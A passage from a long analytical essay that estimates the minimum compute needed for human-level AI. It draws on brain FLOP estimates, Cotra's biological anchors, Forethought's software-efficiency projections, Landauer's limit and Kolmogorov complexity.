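The lowest well-known figures come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of AI. In a discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, which Byrnes quotes, Yudkowsky said that a superintelligence "can probably do human-equivalent human-speed general intelligence on a 286", a processor Intel introduced in 1982. He guessed that human designers' progress might level off at general intelligence on a home computer from 1995, and that they would need a hundred or a thousand years to get fairly close to that.

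| Estimate | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Metaculus median, early 2023 | 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Carlsmith, central estimate | 10¹⁵ |
| Byrnes, called a very conservative upper bound | 10¹⁴ |
| V4-Pro at 20 tokens a second, for comparison | 2 × 10¹² |
| Yudkowsky, home computer of 1995 | roughly 10⁸ |
| Yudkowsky, 286 | roughly 10⁶ |

Byrnes knows of no written justification for Yudkowsky's claims. A 12.5-megahertz 286 is too slow to do one multiplication per pixel on even a small black-and-white video of 320 × 240 pixels. At 25 frames a second, it has about six clock cycles per pixel, and a multiplication takes more than that. But a clever program could skip most of each frame, and an AI that works only with text would not need video. Yudkowsky also allowed that the system might have worse motor control than a person.

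Memory is the harder problem for a 286, which can address at most 16 megabytes. At the rate Byrnes uses for Kim Peek, that would hold the text of about fifty books. Byrnes suspects that this is too little knowledge to act like a person in a complicated world, and that the chip is too slow to work out missing knowledge as needed. This is also a hunch, though a plausible one. No proof rules out Yudkowsky's figures, but they don't lower the upper bound because no working example supports them.

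### Twenty watts is not a number of FLOP

The brain's power use is easy to measure, but it is weak evidence of how much arithmetic the brain's work requires. Carlsmith's main range runs from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and every figure in it is compatible with the same 20 watts. The brain would be doing the equivalent of 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule at the bottom of the range and 10,000 times as many at the top.

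Low power use can come from efficient hardware as well as from a method that needs little computation. In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell argues that much of the brain's efficiency comes from its hardware. The brain runs at about 0.07 volts, while a chip uses around one volt. Its neurons are slow, firing at most about a thousand times a second, and its synapses store information where they use it. Cannell estimates that a graphics chip with a similar rate of operations draws about 300 watts, and the brain about 10. If so, a computer could match the brain's arithmetic and still use about 30 times as much power.

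Electricity use hardly affects the danger from AI. In a reply to a reader, Byrnes calculates that a machine using 1,000 times as much power as a brain would cost about $2 an hour to run at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Almost anyone who wanted a human-level AI could afford that. They might lack the chips, though, and the number they would need depends on how much arithmetic, memory and communication the AI requires.

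### Brains do work that chips handle badly

A chip runs fastest on large, regular blocks of multiplications, because it can fetch a number from memory once and use it many times. In the brain, by contrast, each neuron links to only a tiny fraction of the others, and most neurons are silent at any moment. Cannell thinks a single graphics chip has enough arithmetic to run a brain-sized network at the brain's slow speed, but less than a thousandth of the memory it would need. At about 5 bits per synapse, 10¹⁴ synapses take up about 60 terabytes, the memory of about 800 H100s.

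Cannell estimates that running one brain-sized network takes about 1,000 chips. The same chips could run about 1,000 copies at once, an average of one chip per copy, because all the copies can share the stored connections. Moving data on this hardware also takes far more energy than in a brain. Reading every connection once, from memory about 3 centimetres away, would take around 3 kilojoules, so 100 readings a second would draw 300 kilowatts. In the brain, the connections stay in place and only the neurons' signals travel, which Cannell estimates is about 10,000 times more efficient.

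In a comment on Byrnes's essay, a reader applies the same objection to the gaming card. To run the brain's sparse connections as regular blocks, a chip would have to process at least ten times as many entries, most of them zeros, about 100 times a second. That comes to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s instead of 10¹⁴. The chip could instead fetch only the connections it needs, but it would then have to read about 10¹⁴ bytes a second. The RTX 4090 can read 10¹², so this would take about 100 cards.

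Byrnes answers that a program doesn't need to store anywhere near 10¹⁴ separate connections if the knowledge in them fits into far less space. The critic replies that compression increases the computation needed for each answer, because a compact network must use nearly all of its parameters every time, whereas a larger, sparser one can look up the few it needs. On this view, brains use a lot of memory to save computation.

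Byrnes tests this against GPT-3. If a tenth of the cortex handles language and a thought takes 0.3 seconds, then at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the whole cortex, one thought takes 3 × 10¹² FLOP. Byrnes puts a comparable step of GPT-3, including learning, at 3 × 10¹¹. If brains were saving computation, they should use less than GPT-3, but on these figures they use ten times as much. The GPT-3 figure looks too low, however. The usual convention of six FLOP per parameter gives about 10¹², which cuts the gap to a factor of three, and the other inputs are uncertain by much more than that. The comparison gives no sign that the brain gets dramatically more thinking out of each operation, but it is too rough to rule this out.

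Recent language models use extra memory to save computation, as Cannell would expect. V4-Pro uses only about 3% of its parameters for any one token. Still, it has only one parameter for every 60 synapses in Byrnes's count, and a few chips can hold them all.

The minimum compute is the least that any method would need, so Byrnes is right to ask about the brain's useful work instead of its exact wiring. But the brain shows only that the larger, uncompressed design works. Every change to that design, such as compressing 60 terabytes into 10 gigabytes, needs its own evidence that nothing important is lost. Based on the brain alone, roughly 1,000 chips is a safer upper bound on the minimum than one gaming card.

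#### The cost of communication

Some researchers compare the brain with computers by how fast each moves signals around, which they think is the brain's real strength. The research group AI Impacts uses a measure called traversed edges per second, the number of links a computer can follow each second in a large random network. If each spike that crosses a synapse counts as following one link, the brain follows between 2 × 10¹³ and 6 × 10¹⁴ links a second. Eight leading supercomputers had about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every link they could follow per second. At that ratio, a supercomputer that followed links as fast as the brain would have 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

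Paul Christiano made a similar loose estimate and got a very different answer. He compared the brain with Nvidia's V100, a data-centre chip from 2017, and judged that the chip moves information at least as well. Since the V100 does up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, that amount or less might be enough to match the brain. Open Philanthropy published both estimates but warned that Carlsmith had not vetted them.

The AI Impacts figures estimate the size of the supercomputer needed, not the amount of arithmetic it would have to do. A machine with better links and fewer processors would have a lower FLOP/s figure but perform just as well. Machine size is still the more useful number for counting chips, at least until someone designs specialized hardware.

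### Computation inside neurons

Neurons may do much more than add up the spikes they receive. The branches that collect incoming signals can process them on the way, and the cell's chemistry changes over time. One detailed model, which uses a deep neural network to imitate a single neuron, could imply about 10²¹ FLOP/s for the brain, a million times Carlsmith's central estimate. The neuroscientist Eric Jonas told Carlsmith that the computation a single cell might do seems several orders of magnitude more complex now than it did 20 years ago. Neuroscientists also cannot yet reliably measure how a neuron turns inputs into outputs in a living, behaving animal.

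Carlsmith argues that whatever happens inside a neuron can affect the rest of the brain only through the signals the neuron sends, so a model that reproduces those signals can ignore everything else in the cell. A simple version of the Hodgkin–Huxley model, the classic equations for how a neuron fires, takes about 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron, or around 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to consider even that much detail unnecessary.

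This narrows the problem but doesn't settle it, because the signals themselves might depend on something complicated. The philosopher Rosa Cao pointed out to Carlsmith that chemical reactions in a cell happen on their own, while a computer has to calculate each one. Byrnes's pocket calculator example is a good reply, because the difficulty of simulating a reaction doesn't matter if the reaction's job is simple. In one account of the cortex that Byrnes finds plausible, much of the activity in a neuron's branches amounts to a few logical operations such as "and" and "or".

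Moravec's estimate left out some of what the retina does, and networks that capture more of it take at least 10,000 times as much computation. But those networks imitate the retina's output in detail, and nobody has shown that seeing requires all that detail. Until someone builds a machine that does a whole brain area's job, hidden computation remains the best reason to think the true figure could be well above 10¹⁵.

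### A program that nobody finds

People might never find a program for general intelligence that needs little compute. That possibility matters when using the argument's conclusion to predict when AI will arrive, but it doesn't weaken the conclusion itself.

Yudkowsky thinks the minimum compute is tiny, but he is one of the sharpest critics of using the brain's computing power to predict when AI will arrive. In his imaginary dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Moravec predicts strong AI for around 2010, based on when hardware would match the brain. Yudkowsky calls this "a completely broken justification", even if AI did happen to arrive that year. He argues that the answers people want about the future usually depend on many causes at once, and hardware is only one of them.

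How hard it will be to find the brain's method depends partly on what makes the brain work. Some people think evolution gave it a lot of finely tuned machinery that programmers would struggle to reproduce. If so, AI might stay less efficient than the brain for a long time. Byrnes thinks the tuning matters but that a small team could do it by trial and error. Nobody has yet reproduced the brain's method, and Byrnes's own main doubt is that researchers will miss one of its principles and never need to find it, because AI will work without it on larger computers.

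### Smaller brains and differences among people

If much smaller brains could do most of what human brains do, the upper bound on the compute needed would drop. In a 2018 interview that Byrnes quotes, Christiano observed that playing chess better than any human takes a much smaller brain than an insect's. Byrnes roughly checked this by comparing a superhuman chess program, which has fewer than 50 million parameters, with a honey bee, which has perhaps a billion synapses. Christiano also suggested that a brain designed for science and engineering might far outcompete people at those tasks even if it were no more powerful than a crow's.

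Chess shows that people are poor judges of how much computation a task needs, and that a design made for one task can need very little. But no crow does science. The idea of a scientist with a crow-sized brain is a guess about a design nobody has seen, so it doesn't lower the bound as a working example would.

Brain size is an unreliable measure of ability, and the amount of computation alone doesn't explain what sets humans apart. According to Cannell, an elephant has about 250 billion neurons and a human about 80 billion. Most of the elephant's neurons are outside the neocortex, the part of the brain most closely tied to reasoning. But the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, compared with 20 billion in humans, and neither animal has developed advanced technology.

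In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo and Yudkowsky disagree about why humans are so much more capable than chimpanzees. Ngo notes that the human brain is only three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and doubts that its basic methods changed much in the short time since the two species split. Ngo thinks chimpanzees fall short mainly because they never evolved to apply their intelligence to skills like technology, which are most useful in a culture that can pass them on. If that is right, a chimpanzee-sized network with suitable training might do much of what people do. That would lower the bound by a factor of three or four, a small change compared with Carlsmith's range, which spans a factor of 10,000.

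Yudkowsky draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. In another exchange with Ngo, he calls humanity "exactly the species that finds it barely possible to do science". He argues that if less intelligence had been enough, an earlier, less intelligent species would have developed science first. Ngo objects that humans may only just have managed civilisation, and that many of the inventions behind it took much less intelligence than modern science does. Even if Yudkowsky is right, his argument applies to brains that evolved for other purposes, so it gives no lower limit for a machine that people design for science from the start.

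The differences among people are more useful evidence. Von Neumann could do work that very few others could, yet his brain was not vastly larger than theirs and did not use vastly more power. An upper bound on the compute needed to match an ordinary person is therefore roughly an upper bound for an outstanding scientist too, so Byrnes can set a high standard of ability without raising the estimate. In the discussion of Ngo's essay, the researcher Beth Barnes compared human variation to a search through a billion slightly different settings of the same system, in which the best will be far better than the average. Ngo thought Yudkowsky would reply that members of one interbreeding species cannot differ very much, at least at the top. On either view, better settings can add ability without adding computation, though von Neumann's example does not show which settings made the difference.

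## The human lifetime as proof that learning can be cheap

Newborn babies know no chemistry, law or programming, yet by their early thirties some of them are experts. Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing power allows a rough calculation of what that learning takes. Thirty-two years are about 10⁹ seconds, so the total is

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁴ FLOP

Under Carlsmith's main range for the brain's computing speed, 32 years of human learning could take from 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP. At the central figure of 10²⁴ FLOP, one H100 running at top speed would also need 32 years. A thousand H100s at 30% of top speed would need less than six weeks.

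If a computer could learn as efficiently as a person does, 10²⁴ FLOP would be an upper bound on the training compute needed to match a human expert in one field. Recent models have all taken more:

| Learner | Training compute (FLOP) | Human lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| A person, from birth to 32 | 10²⁴ | 1 |
| V4.1-Flash | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 |
| V4-Pro | 10²⁵ | 10 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 |
| GPT-6 Astra, guessed from the trend | 3 × 10²⁷ | 3,000 |

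The gap in reading is much wider. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) calculates that a person would need about 100 lifetimes to read GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens. At the same speed, roughly three tokens a second, V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens would take 11,000 lifetimes of reading day and night. A count of words leaves out what people learn from sight and touch, but people born blind also become lawyers and programmers.

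V4-Pro took in 11,000 times as much text as a person does with only ten times the compute, because its training used about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. A brain does about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP in the third of a second it takes to read one. People apparently make up for seeing fewer words by processing each one much more.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra wrote the report for Open Philanthropy to forecast "transformative AI", meaning a model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It asks how much compute it would take to train such a model with the methods of 2020. Cotra had no direct way to tell, so the report starts from six quantities in biology, called anchors, and gives each a weight. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* lists the results:

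| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime, adjusted | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short tasks | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium tasks | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long tasks | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% of the weight covers the possibility that all six estimates are too low. The three brain-sized networks differ in how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has helped, from a second to decades. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, Cotra said that the combined estimate spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

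The evolution anchor adds up the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons. Those appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra assumes that the typical ancestor was about as clever as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system does perhaps 10⁴ FLOP/s, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time:

10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ s = 10⁴¹ FLOP

This is 17 orders of magnitude more computation than a brain does in one human lifetime. Today's seven or eight billion human brains together do about as much computation per second as the worms, but for most of that history there were few humans or none.

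Cotra raised the lifetime figure a thousandfold, to 10²⁷ FLOP, then lowered the probability that amounts of compute companies could already afford would be enough. One reason for the increase was that existing models needed far more data than a person gets. Another was that, in Cotra's comparison, human inventions typically took 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to make as their natural counterparts. Cotra calls the choice of a thousand somewhat arbitrary. David Schneider-Joseph, in a comment relayed in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, objects that comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys have little to do with the state of AI in 2020, because they would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later.

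Byrnes argues in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* that the adjustment should go the other way. Carlsmith's figure already converts the brain's activity into operations on a chip, so a further penalty for human engineering counts the same disadvantage twice. Byrnes compares this to estimating electricity use. A machine doing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s might draw 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times as much as a brain. Nobody would then multiply that figure by another thousand, to 200 megawatts, on the grounds that human inventions are usually less efficient than natural ones.

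Byrnes expects an AI to need less compute if it doesn't imitate the brain's cells, and that would apply to learning too. For example, some circuits of about 30 neurons only send a wave of activity around in a loop, and a programmer could replace one with a single line of code that computes a sine wave. Thirty years of learning may also be more than enough, since the smartest 15-year-olds program better than most adults.

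Cotra's strongest objection is that companies could have afforded a run of 10²⁴ FLOP by 2020, for around $10 million, so if that were enough for transformative AI, someone should already have built it. Byrnes replies that the necessary algorithm had not been found. Byrnes's essay assumes that human learning relies on a method very different from today's neural networks, and that people will eventually understand it. The two positions are compatible, because Cotra was asking about the methods of 2020. Byrnes's version of the question is the relevant one for the minimum compute, but it doesn't address what finding the method would take.

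### Whether to count evolution's search

Cotra mentions that babies may be born with some grasp of faces, physical objects and the structure of language. Their brains also come with a way of learning that works on very little data and took hundreds of millions of years to evolve. People who would count evolution's computation say that a human lifetime is only the last stage of a very large training run and uses little of its total compute.

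Evolution's search for the design of the human brain doesn't count towards the minimum training compute, because only the first group to discover a method has to do the search. Someone who already has the design of a newborn's brain, in a form a computer can run, needs only enough compute for the learning that happens in childhood. For the first group, the total compute evolution used is a rough upper bound on what the search would take.

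A child also learns from the work of earlier generations, but much of that work is available as text, so developers can train a model on it without repeating the computation that produced it. About 100 billion people have ever lived, and if each had used 10²⁴ FLOP, that computation would total 10³⁵ FLOP.

10⁴¹ FLOP may be too low even as an upper bound on the search. In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Sempere (2022) points out that Cotra counts only what happens inside the animals' brains. Repeating evolution on a computer would also require simulating the animals' environment, because neurons respond to their surroundings. Sempere doesn't know how detailed that simulation would have to be, and mentions both the video game Minecraft, at about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, and a weather supercomputer, at 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

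The total depends heavily on how detailed the simulated environment must be. If all the animals could share one simulated world, running the weather computer for 10¹⁶ seconds would add 6 × 10³² FLOP, which is negligible beside 10⁴¹. If every worm needed its own Minecraft world, the total would rise to about 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP. Cotra's figure holds only if a worm's surroundings take no more than about 10,000 operations a second to simulate, which is very little for a patch of soil. However, researchers are unlikely to search as blindly as evolution did. Misha Yagudin, who reviewed Sempere's essay, expects AI to need less compute than evolution used.

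### What a small genome implies

The human genome limits how much a newborn can have inherited through DNA. It has about three billion letters, and each is one of four kinds, so it holds two bits per letter, or 750 megabytes in total. Cannell estimates that the strengths of the connections in a brain would fill about 60 terabytes, 80,000 times as much. The genome is therefore too small to specify what an adult knows, connection by connection. It can hold only rules for growing a brain and for learning, and it must also encode the rest of the body.

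The design needed to build general AI with only the compute a brain uses to learn during childhood may thus be fairly short, perhaps a thousandth of the size of a leading open model. It could be longer as a computer program, because the program would have to spell out some steps that the chemistry of a growing embryo carries out by itself.

A short design can still be very hard to find. A 16-byte encryption key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a computer trying a trillion a second would need 10¹⁹ years to try them all. Evolution's search was easier because a slightly better genome already helps the animal that carries it, whereas an almost correct key is useless. But evolution had to test each genome by letting an animal live.

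Cotra's genome anchor puts a price on such a search. It assumes that researchers have to find about 7.5 × 10⁸ numbers, one for each byte of the genome, and that they can judge a candidate only after it has learned for an average of five years, or 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds. Cotra's model runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, ten times the estimate for a brain. At roughly one trial per number, the search takes

10¹⁶ FLOP/s × 1.6 × 10⁸ s × 7.5 × 10⁸ ≈ 10³³ FLOP

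That is a billion lifetimes of learning to find information that would fit on one or two CD-ROMs. Cotra doubts that researchers could manage the search even with this much compute, and uses mice as a check. A mouse's genome is about as large as a human's, but its brain is far smaller. If genome size determined the compute needed, someone in 2020 should have been able to spend about $2 million to train a network the size of a mouse's brain to pick up new video games as people do. Several groups had tried to build models that learn such skills quickly, and none had succeeded.

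### Yudkowsky's critique and Alexander's reassessment

Yudkowsky wrote *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* largely as an attack on Cotra's report. Scott Alexander summarized the dispute in 2022 in *Biological Anchors*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. According to the post, Cotra's model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Yudkowsky rejected the method and expected AI sooner.

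Yudkowsky did not trust the anchors, because an AI does not have to develop the way a brain did. He also expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant before the required compute was available. Alexander compares this to aircraft. Nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 but many people could in 1920, and no chart of steady progress in engineering would have shown this change.

*Bio Anchors*, an excerpt from Alexander's essay, recounts that when Yudkowsky had to offer his own biological comparison, he placed AI training somewhere between a human childhood and evolution. Evolution found good designs by blind chance, while a child starts with a brain that already learns well. AI researchers fall between the two because they have some knowledge to guide them, but less than someone who already had the brain's design. This is sensible, but the two ends are 17 orders of magnitude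 of compute apart, so it hardly narrows the estimate.

By February 2026, when Alexander published *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* in Astral Codex Ten, a date in the 2050s for human-level AI no longer looked plausible. Alexander mostly blames one input, the rate at which better methods reduce the compute needed for training. Cotra had assumed efficiency gains of about 30% a year and admitted doing "very little research" on them. Epoch AI puts them at about 200%. With growth in the compute itself included, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold that Cotra's inputs implied. Putting Epoch AI's numbers into a later version of the model moves its date to about 2030.

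Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was partly right. No new approach has overturned the trends, and the smooth progress Cotra relied on has mostly continued. But Yudkowsky had argued that AI would come before 2050 either way, because people would invent other methods if the existing ones were too slow, and Alexander thinks this reasoning has held up.

According to Alexander, the choice of anchors hardly mattered to the forecast. The highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the date. The choice matters much more for a limit on compute. When effective compute grows tenfold a year, an error of three orders of magnitude moves a forecast by three years. In a treaty, the same error could change the limit from a thousand chips to one.

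Epoch AI's rate also allows a rough check on the lifetime anchor. Threefold gains each year for the six years since 2020 multiply to about 700-fold, so the guess of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-6 Astra would equal about 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 methods. That is some 200 times the anchor's median. No model has yet changed the world as the Industrial Revolution did, though an effect like that would take time to appear. So far, Cotra seems to have been right to give the anchor little weight. But this is evidence only about the methods people have used since 2020, so it doesn't raise the minimum compute needed.

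### How training compares with use

Human learning also appears to take little computation relative to later work, based on a comparison in Byrnes's essay on hardware. Raising a newborn to be a competent engineer of 20 takes about 20 times as much computation as a year of that engineer's work. For AI, Byrnes quotes an estimate by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy that training might take "several hundred million" times as much as a year of use. On these figures, the ratio of training to running compute is about seven orders of magnitude lower for brains than for AI.

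Karnofsky's number was a projection for future models, and the gap is smaller for V4-Pro. Its training took as much compute as running one copy for about 160,000 years at 20 tokens a second, which is 8,000 times the human ratio. A faster copy would narrow the gap further, because it would use more compute each year.

One explanation for the difference is that brains get too little training for their size. The scaling laws for language models imply that a network as large as the brain should train for millions of years. Byrnes thinks this explains at most part of the difference. People's skills often level off after some years of practice, which would be odd if their brains were severely undertrained. He also sees no strong reason to expect scaling laws fitted to language models to hold for the cortex.

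If AI could match the human ratio of learning compute to running compute, anyone with the hardware to run a human-level system could also train one. Byrnes estimates that running such a system takes no more than 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so twenty years of learning would take about 6 × 10²² FLOP. A hundred gaming cards could do that in three months at top speed, if their memory and connections were fast enough. Byrnes is unsure how much this matters for controlling AI, since he expects the parameters of large models to leak anyway.

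Fitting a childhood's learning into months would require running most of it in parallel. In the earlier essay, Byrnes cites AlphaStar, a program for playing the video game StarCraft that Google DeepMind trained with 10²³ FLOP in 14 days. At that pace, 10²⁴ FLOP would take 140 days, and the system would go through about 80 seconds of experience every second. It could not learn that fast if it had to handle objects in the real world, but Byrnes expects books, videos and simulations to be enough.

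### Forethought's twelve orders of magnitude

The research organisation Forethought has tried to estimate how far better software could go beyond human learning. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) concludes that software could increase effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude. (Forethought makes a separate estimate of about six orders for better chips.) The calculation has three steps:

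1. A human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ FLOP, and a future "GPT-6", projected from the growth between earlier GPT models, takes 10²⁹. If each operation is equally useful in both, AI training is 5 orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning.
2. Human learning is itself 4 to 10 orders of magnitude short of the best possible.
3. The total is 9 to 15 orders, with a midpoint of 12.

The "GPT-6" in this calculation is hypothetical. The guess for the real GPT-6 Astra is 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would reduce the first step to 3.5 orders of magnitude.

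The second step comes from Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*. They list seven ways to improve on how people learn and guess a range for each:

| Possible improvement | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Training a smaller network on more data | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Studying only relevant material | 3 to 10 |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 |
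| Escaping the brain's physical limits | 3 to 100 |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 |

The low ends multiply to about 10⁴ and the high ends to about 10¹⁴. Davidson and Houlden found the high end extreme and suspected that some of the gains overlap, so they cut it to 10¹⁰.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the paper calls its apparent rigour "quite disproportionate to the solidity of its epistemic justification", and cites this part as an example. The ranges are guesses, as Davidson and Houlden say repeatedly. Any one of them could be reasonable, but the product of all seven can be far off if most of them err in the same direction.

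The largest entry is also the most doubtful. It rests on the Chinchilla scaling law, under which training a language model uses compute most efficiently at about 20 tokens per parameter. A brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses but gets only about 10⁹ data points in thirty years, counting one per second. Applied to the brain, the law implies that a smaller network with more data could do as well with about 4.5 orders of magnitude less compute, for a total of about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

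Under the same rule, a network trained with 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP would have about 500 million parameters and 10 billion tokens of training data. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, was three times that size and came nowhere near human ability. If the brain's learning method is much better than GPT-2's, as Forethought could argue, there is little reason to expect a law fitted to models like GPT-2 to hold for the brain.

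Several other gains would not help someone with little compute. Better coordination makes a team of AI copies more capable but does not reduce the compute needed to train them. Davidson and Houlden include demonstrations of superhuman performance in the best teaching material, but producing them would require a superhuman AI.

The most important limitation of Davidson and Houlden's estimate is that its 4 to 10 orders of magnitude describe how much more capability a fixed amount of training compute could yield. They think the room to reduce compute for a fixed capability "could be much smaller". The two gains would be equal if a better method helped equally at every scale, but very small training runs leave too little computation to learn much. Twelve orders of magnitude below 10²⁹ is 10¹⁷ FLOP, which one H100 could do in under two minutes and a brain in about the same time. Even a narrow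 tool like AlphaFold took a thousand times more. The estimate therefore cannot serve as a forecast of how little compute a human-level system could need.

The most plausible gain comes from studying only relevant material. Even a dedicated researcher spends at most eight hours a day on focused learning, and much of that on subjects unrelated to the job. Keeping only the relevant study could reduce the lifetime figure from 10²⁴ to perhaps 10²³ FLOP. This is a conjecture, because no human expert has grown up that way, and play and idle conversation may teach children things that later study depends on.

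## What physics and mathematics rule out

Brains and human lifetimes give only upper bounds on the compute needed. The best-known candidate for a lower bound comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer, who argued in 1961 that any machine must release some heat when it erases information.

### The energy needed to erase a bit

A bit that could be either 0 or 1 has two possible states. Erasing it means forcing it to 0 whatever it was before, which leaves only one. Physicists measure this kind of uncertainty by entropy, which is k ln W for W equally likely states, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Erasure therefore lowers the bit's entropy from k ln 2 to zero. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. At temperature T, that takes heat of at least

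E = kT ln 2 = (1.38 × 10⁻²³) × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

at a room temperature of 300 kelvin. One joule can pay for about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. Cooling the chip in a warm room doesn't help, because the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the colder chip saves.

Ordinary logic erases bits all the time. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. When it outputs 0, the inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10, and the gate keeps no record of which. According to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), a processor can lose as much as one bit per gate in every clock cycle.

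Forethought converts Landauer's limit into FLOP by counting the bits that one operation must lose. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and returns 8, so it loses at least 8. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, which gives about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain would take

10¹⁵ FLOP/s ÷ (3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule) ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁵ watts

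or about 30 microwatts, 600,000 times less than the brain's 20 watts. The 10²⁴ FLOP of a human lifetime would take about 33 kilojoules, less than a phone battery holds. Even the guess of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-6 Astra comes to only 28 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an American home uses in a day.

These figures are the minimum energy needed for a given amount of arithmetic. They put no lower limit on the arithmetic itself, and an algorithm that needed a tenth of the FLOP would also need only a tenth of the minimum energy.

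#### How close chips can get

Forethought estimates that today's chips perform about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, roughly 6.5 orders of magnitude short of the limit. Chips of the present kind will never close most of that gap, because they also have to be reliable. A transistor holds its state behind an energy barrier, and random thermal motion can push it across. As Sarah Constantin explains in *The Transistor Cliff*, transistors start to turn on and off at random when the energy needed to switch them is as small as these thermal fluctuations. The chance of a random jump across a barrier of height E is roughly e^(−E/kT). At kT ln 2 the chance is one half, which makes the stored bit useless. At 25 kT it is about 10⁻¹¹.

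Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that processing a bit reliably takes 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum energy. A simple circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch in any one operation, and charging the wires between them probably takes even more energy than switching them. Their central estimate of the limit for conventional silicon chips is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit FLOP per joule, uncertain by about a factor of five either way. For 16-bit numbers, which take about 16 times the energy, the limit is about 200 times the efficiency of an H100.

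A chip at that limit could do 10¹⁵ 16-bit FLOP/s on 3.4 watts, a sixth of what a brain uses. This is a forecast for one type of chip, so it doesn't bound what other hardware could do.

#### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies only to steps that lose information, and a computer can in principle avoid nearly all of them. For example, one type of gate flips a third bit only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, which the gate leaves unchanged. Running the gate again restores the original bits, so no information is lost. A machine built from such gates accumulates intermediate results, but it can copy out the answer and then clear them by running the calculation backwards.

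Reversible computing takes extra steps and memory and makes the machine slower, but its energy per operation has no known minimum, so even 30 microwatts is no longer a lower bound. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* notes that ideas from reversible computing already save some energy in current hardware. A fully reversible processor is much further off, and Ho and colleagues leave it out of their estimate because the devices would have to be substantially redesigned.

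### How large a program must be

Mathematics offers a different kind of lower bound, on program size. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity, because one line of code can print them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because there are far more strings of that length than there are much shorter programs. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. The choice of programming language changes the measure by at most a constant.

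In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg used this measure to study how simple a powerful learner can be. A predictor, in his paper, is a program that reads the start of an endless sequence of bits and guesses the next one. It learns the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n.

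For any predictor, the proof constructs a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the predictor's guess. The predictor is wrong every time, so it never learns this sequence. A program can print the sequence using only a copy of the predictor and a few instructions for flipping its answers, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. If the predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, this one must be more complex than n, so the predictor's own complexity must be at least about n. Legg also constructed a predictor only slightly larger than n bits that learns all sequences of complexity up to n, so the bound is nearly exact.

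An AI could be dangerous in the ways that people are without meeting the theorem's condition, so the theorem doesn't imply that a powerful AI must be a large program. People count as generally intelligent, yet they don't meet the condition even for small n. A cipher program a few thousand bits long can print a stream of bits that nobody could learn to predict in a lifetime.

#### A short program with an impossible running time

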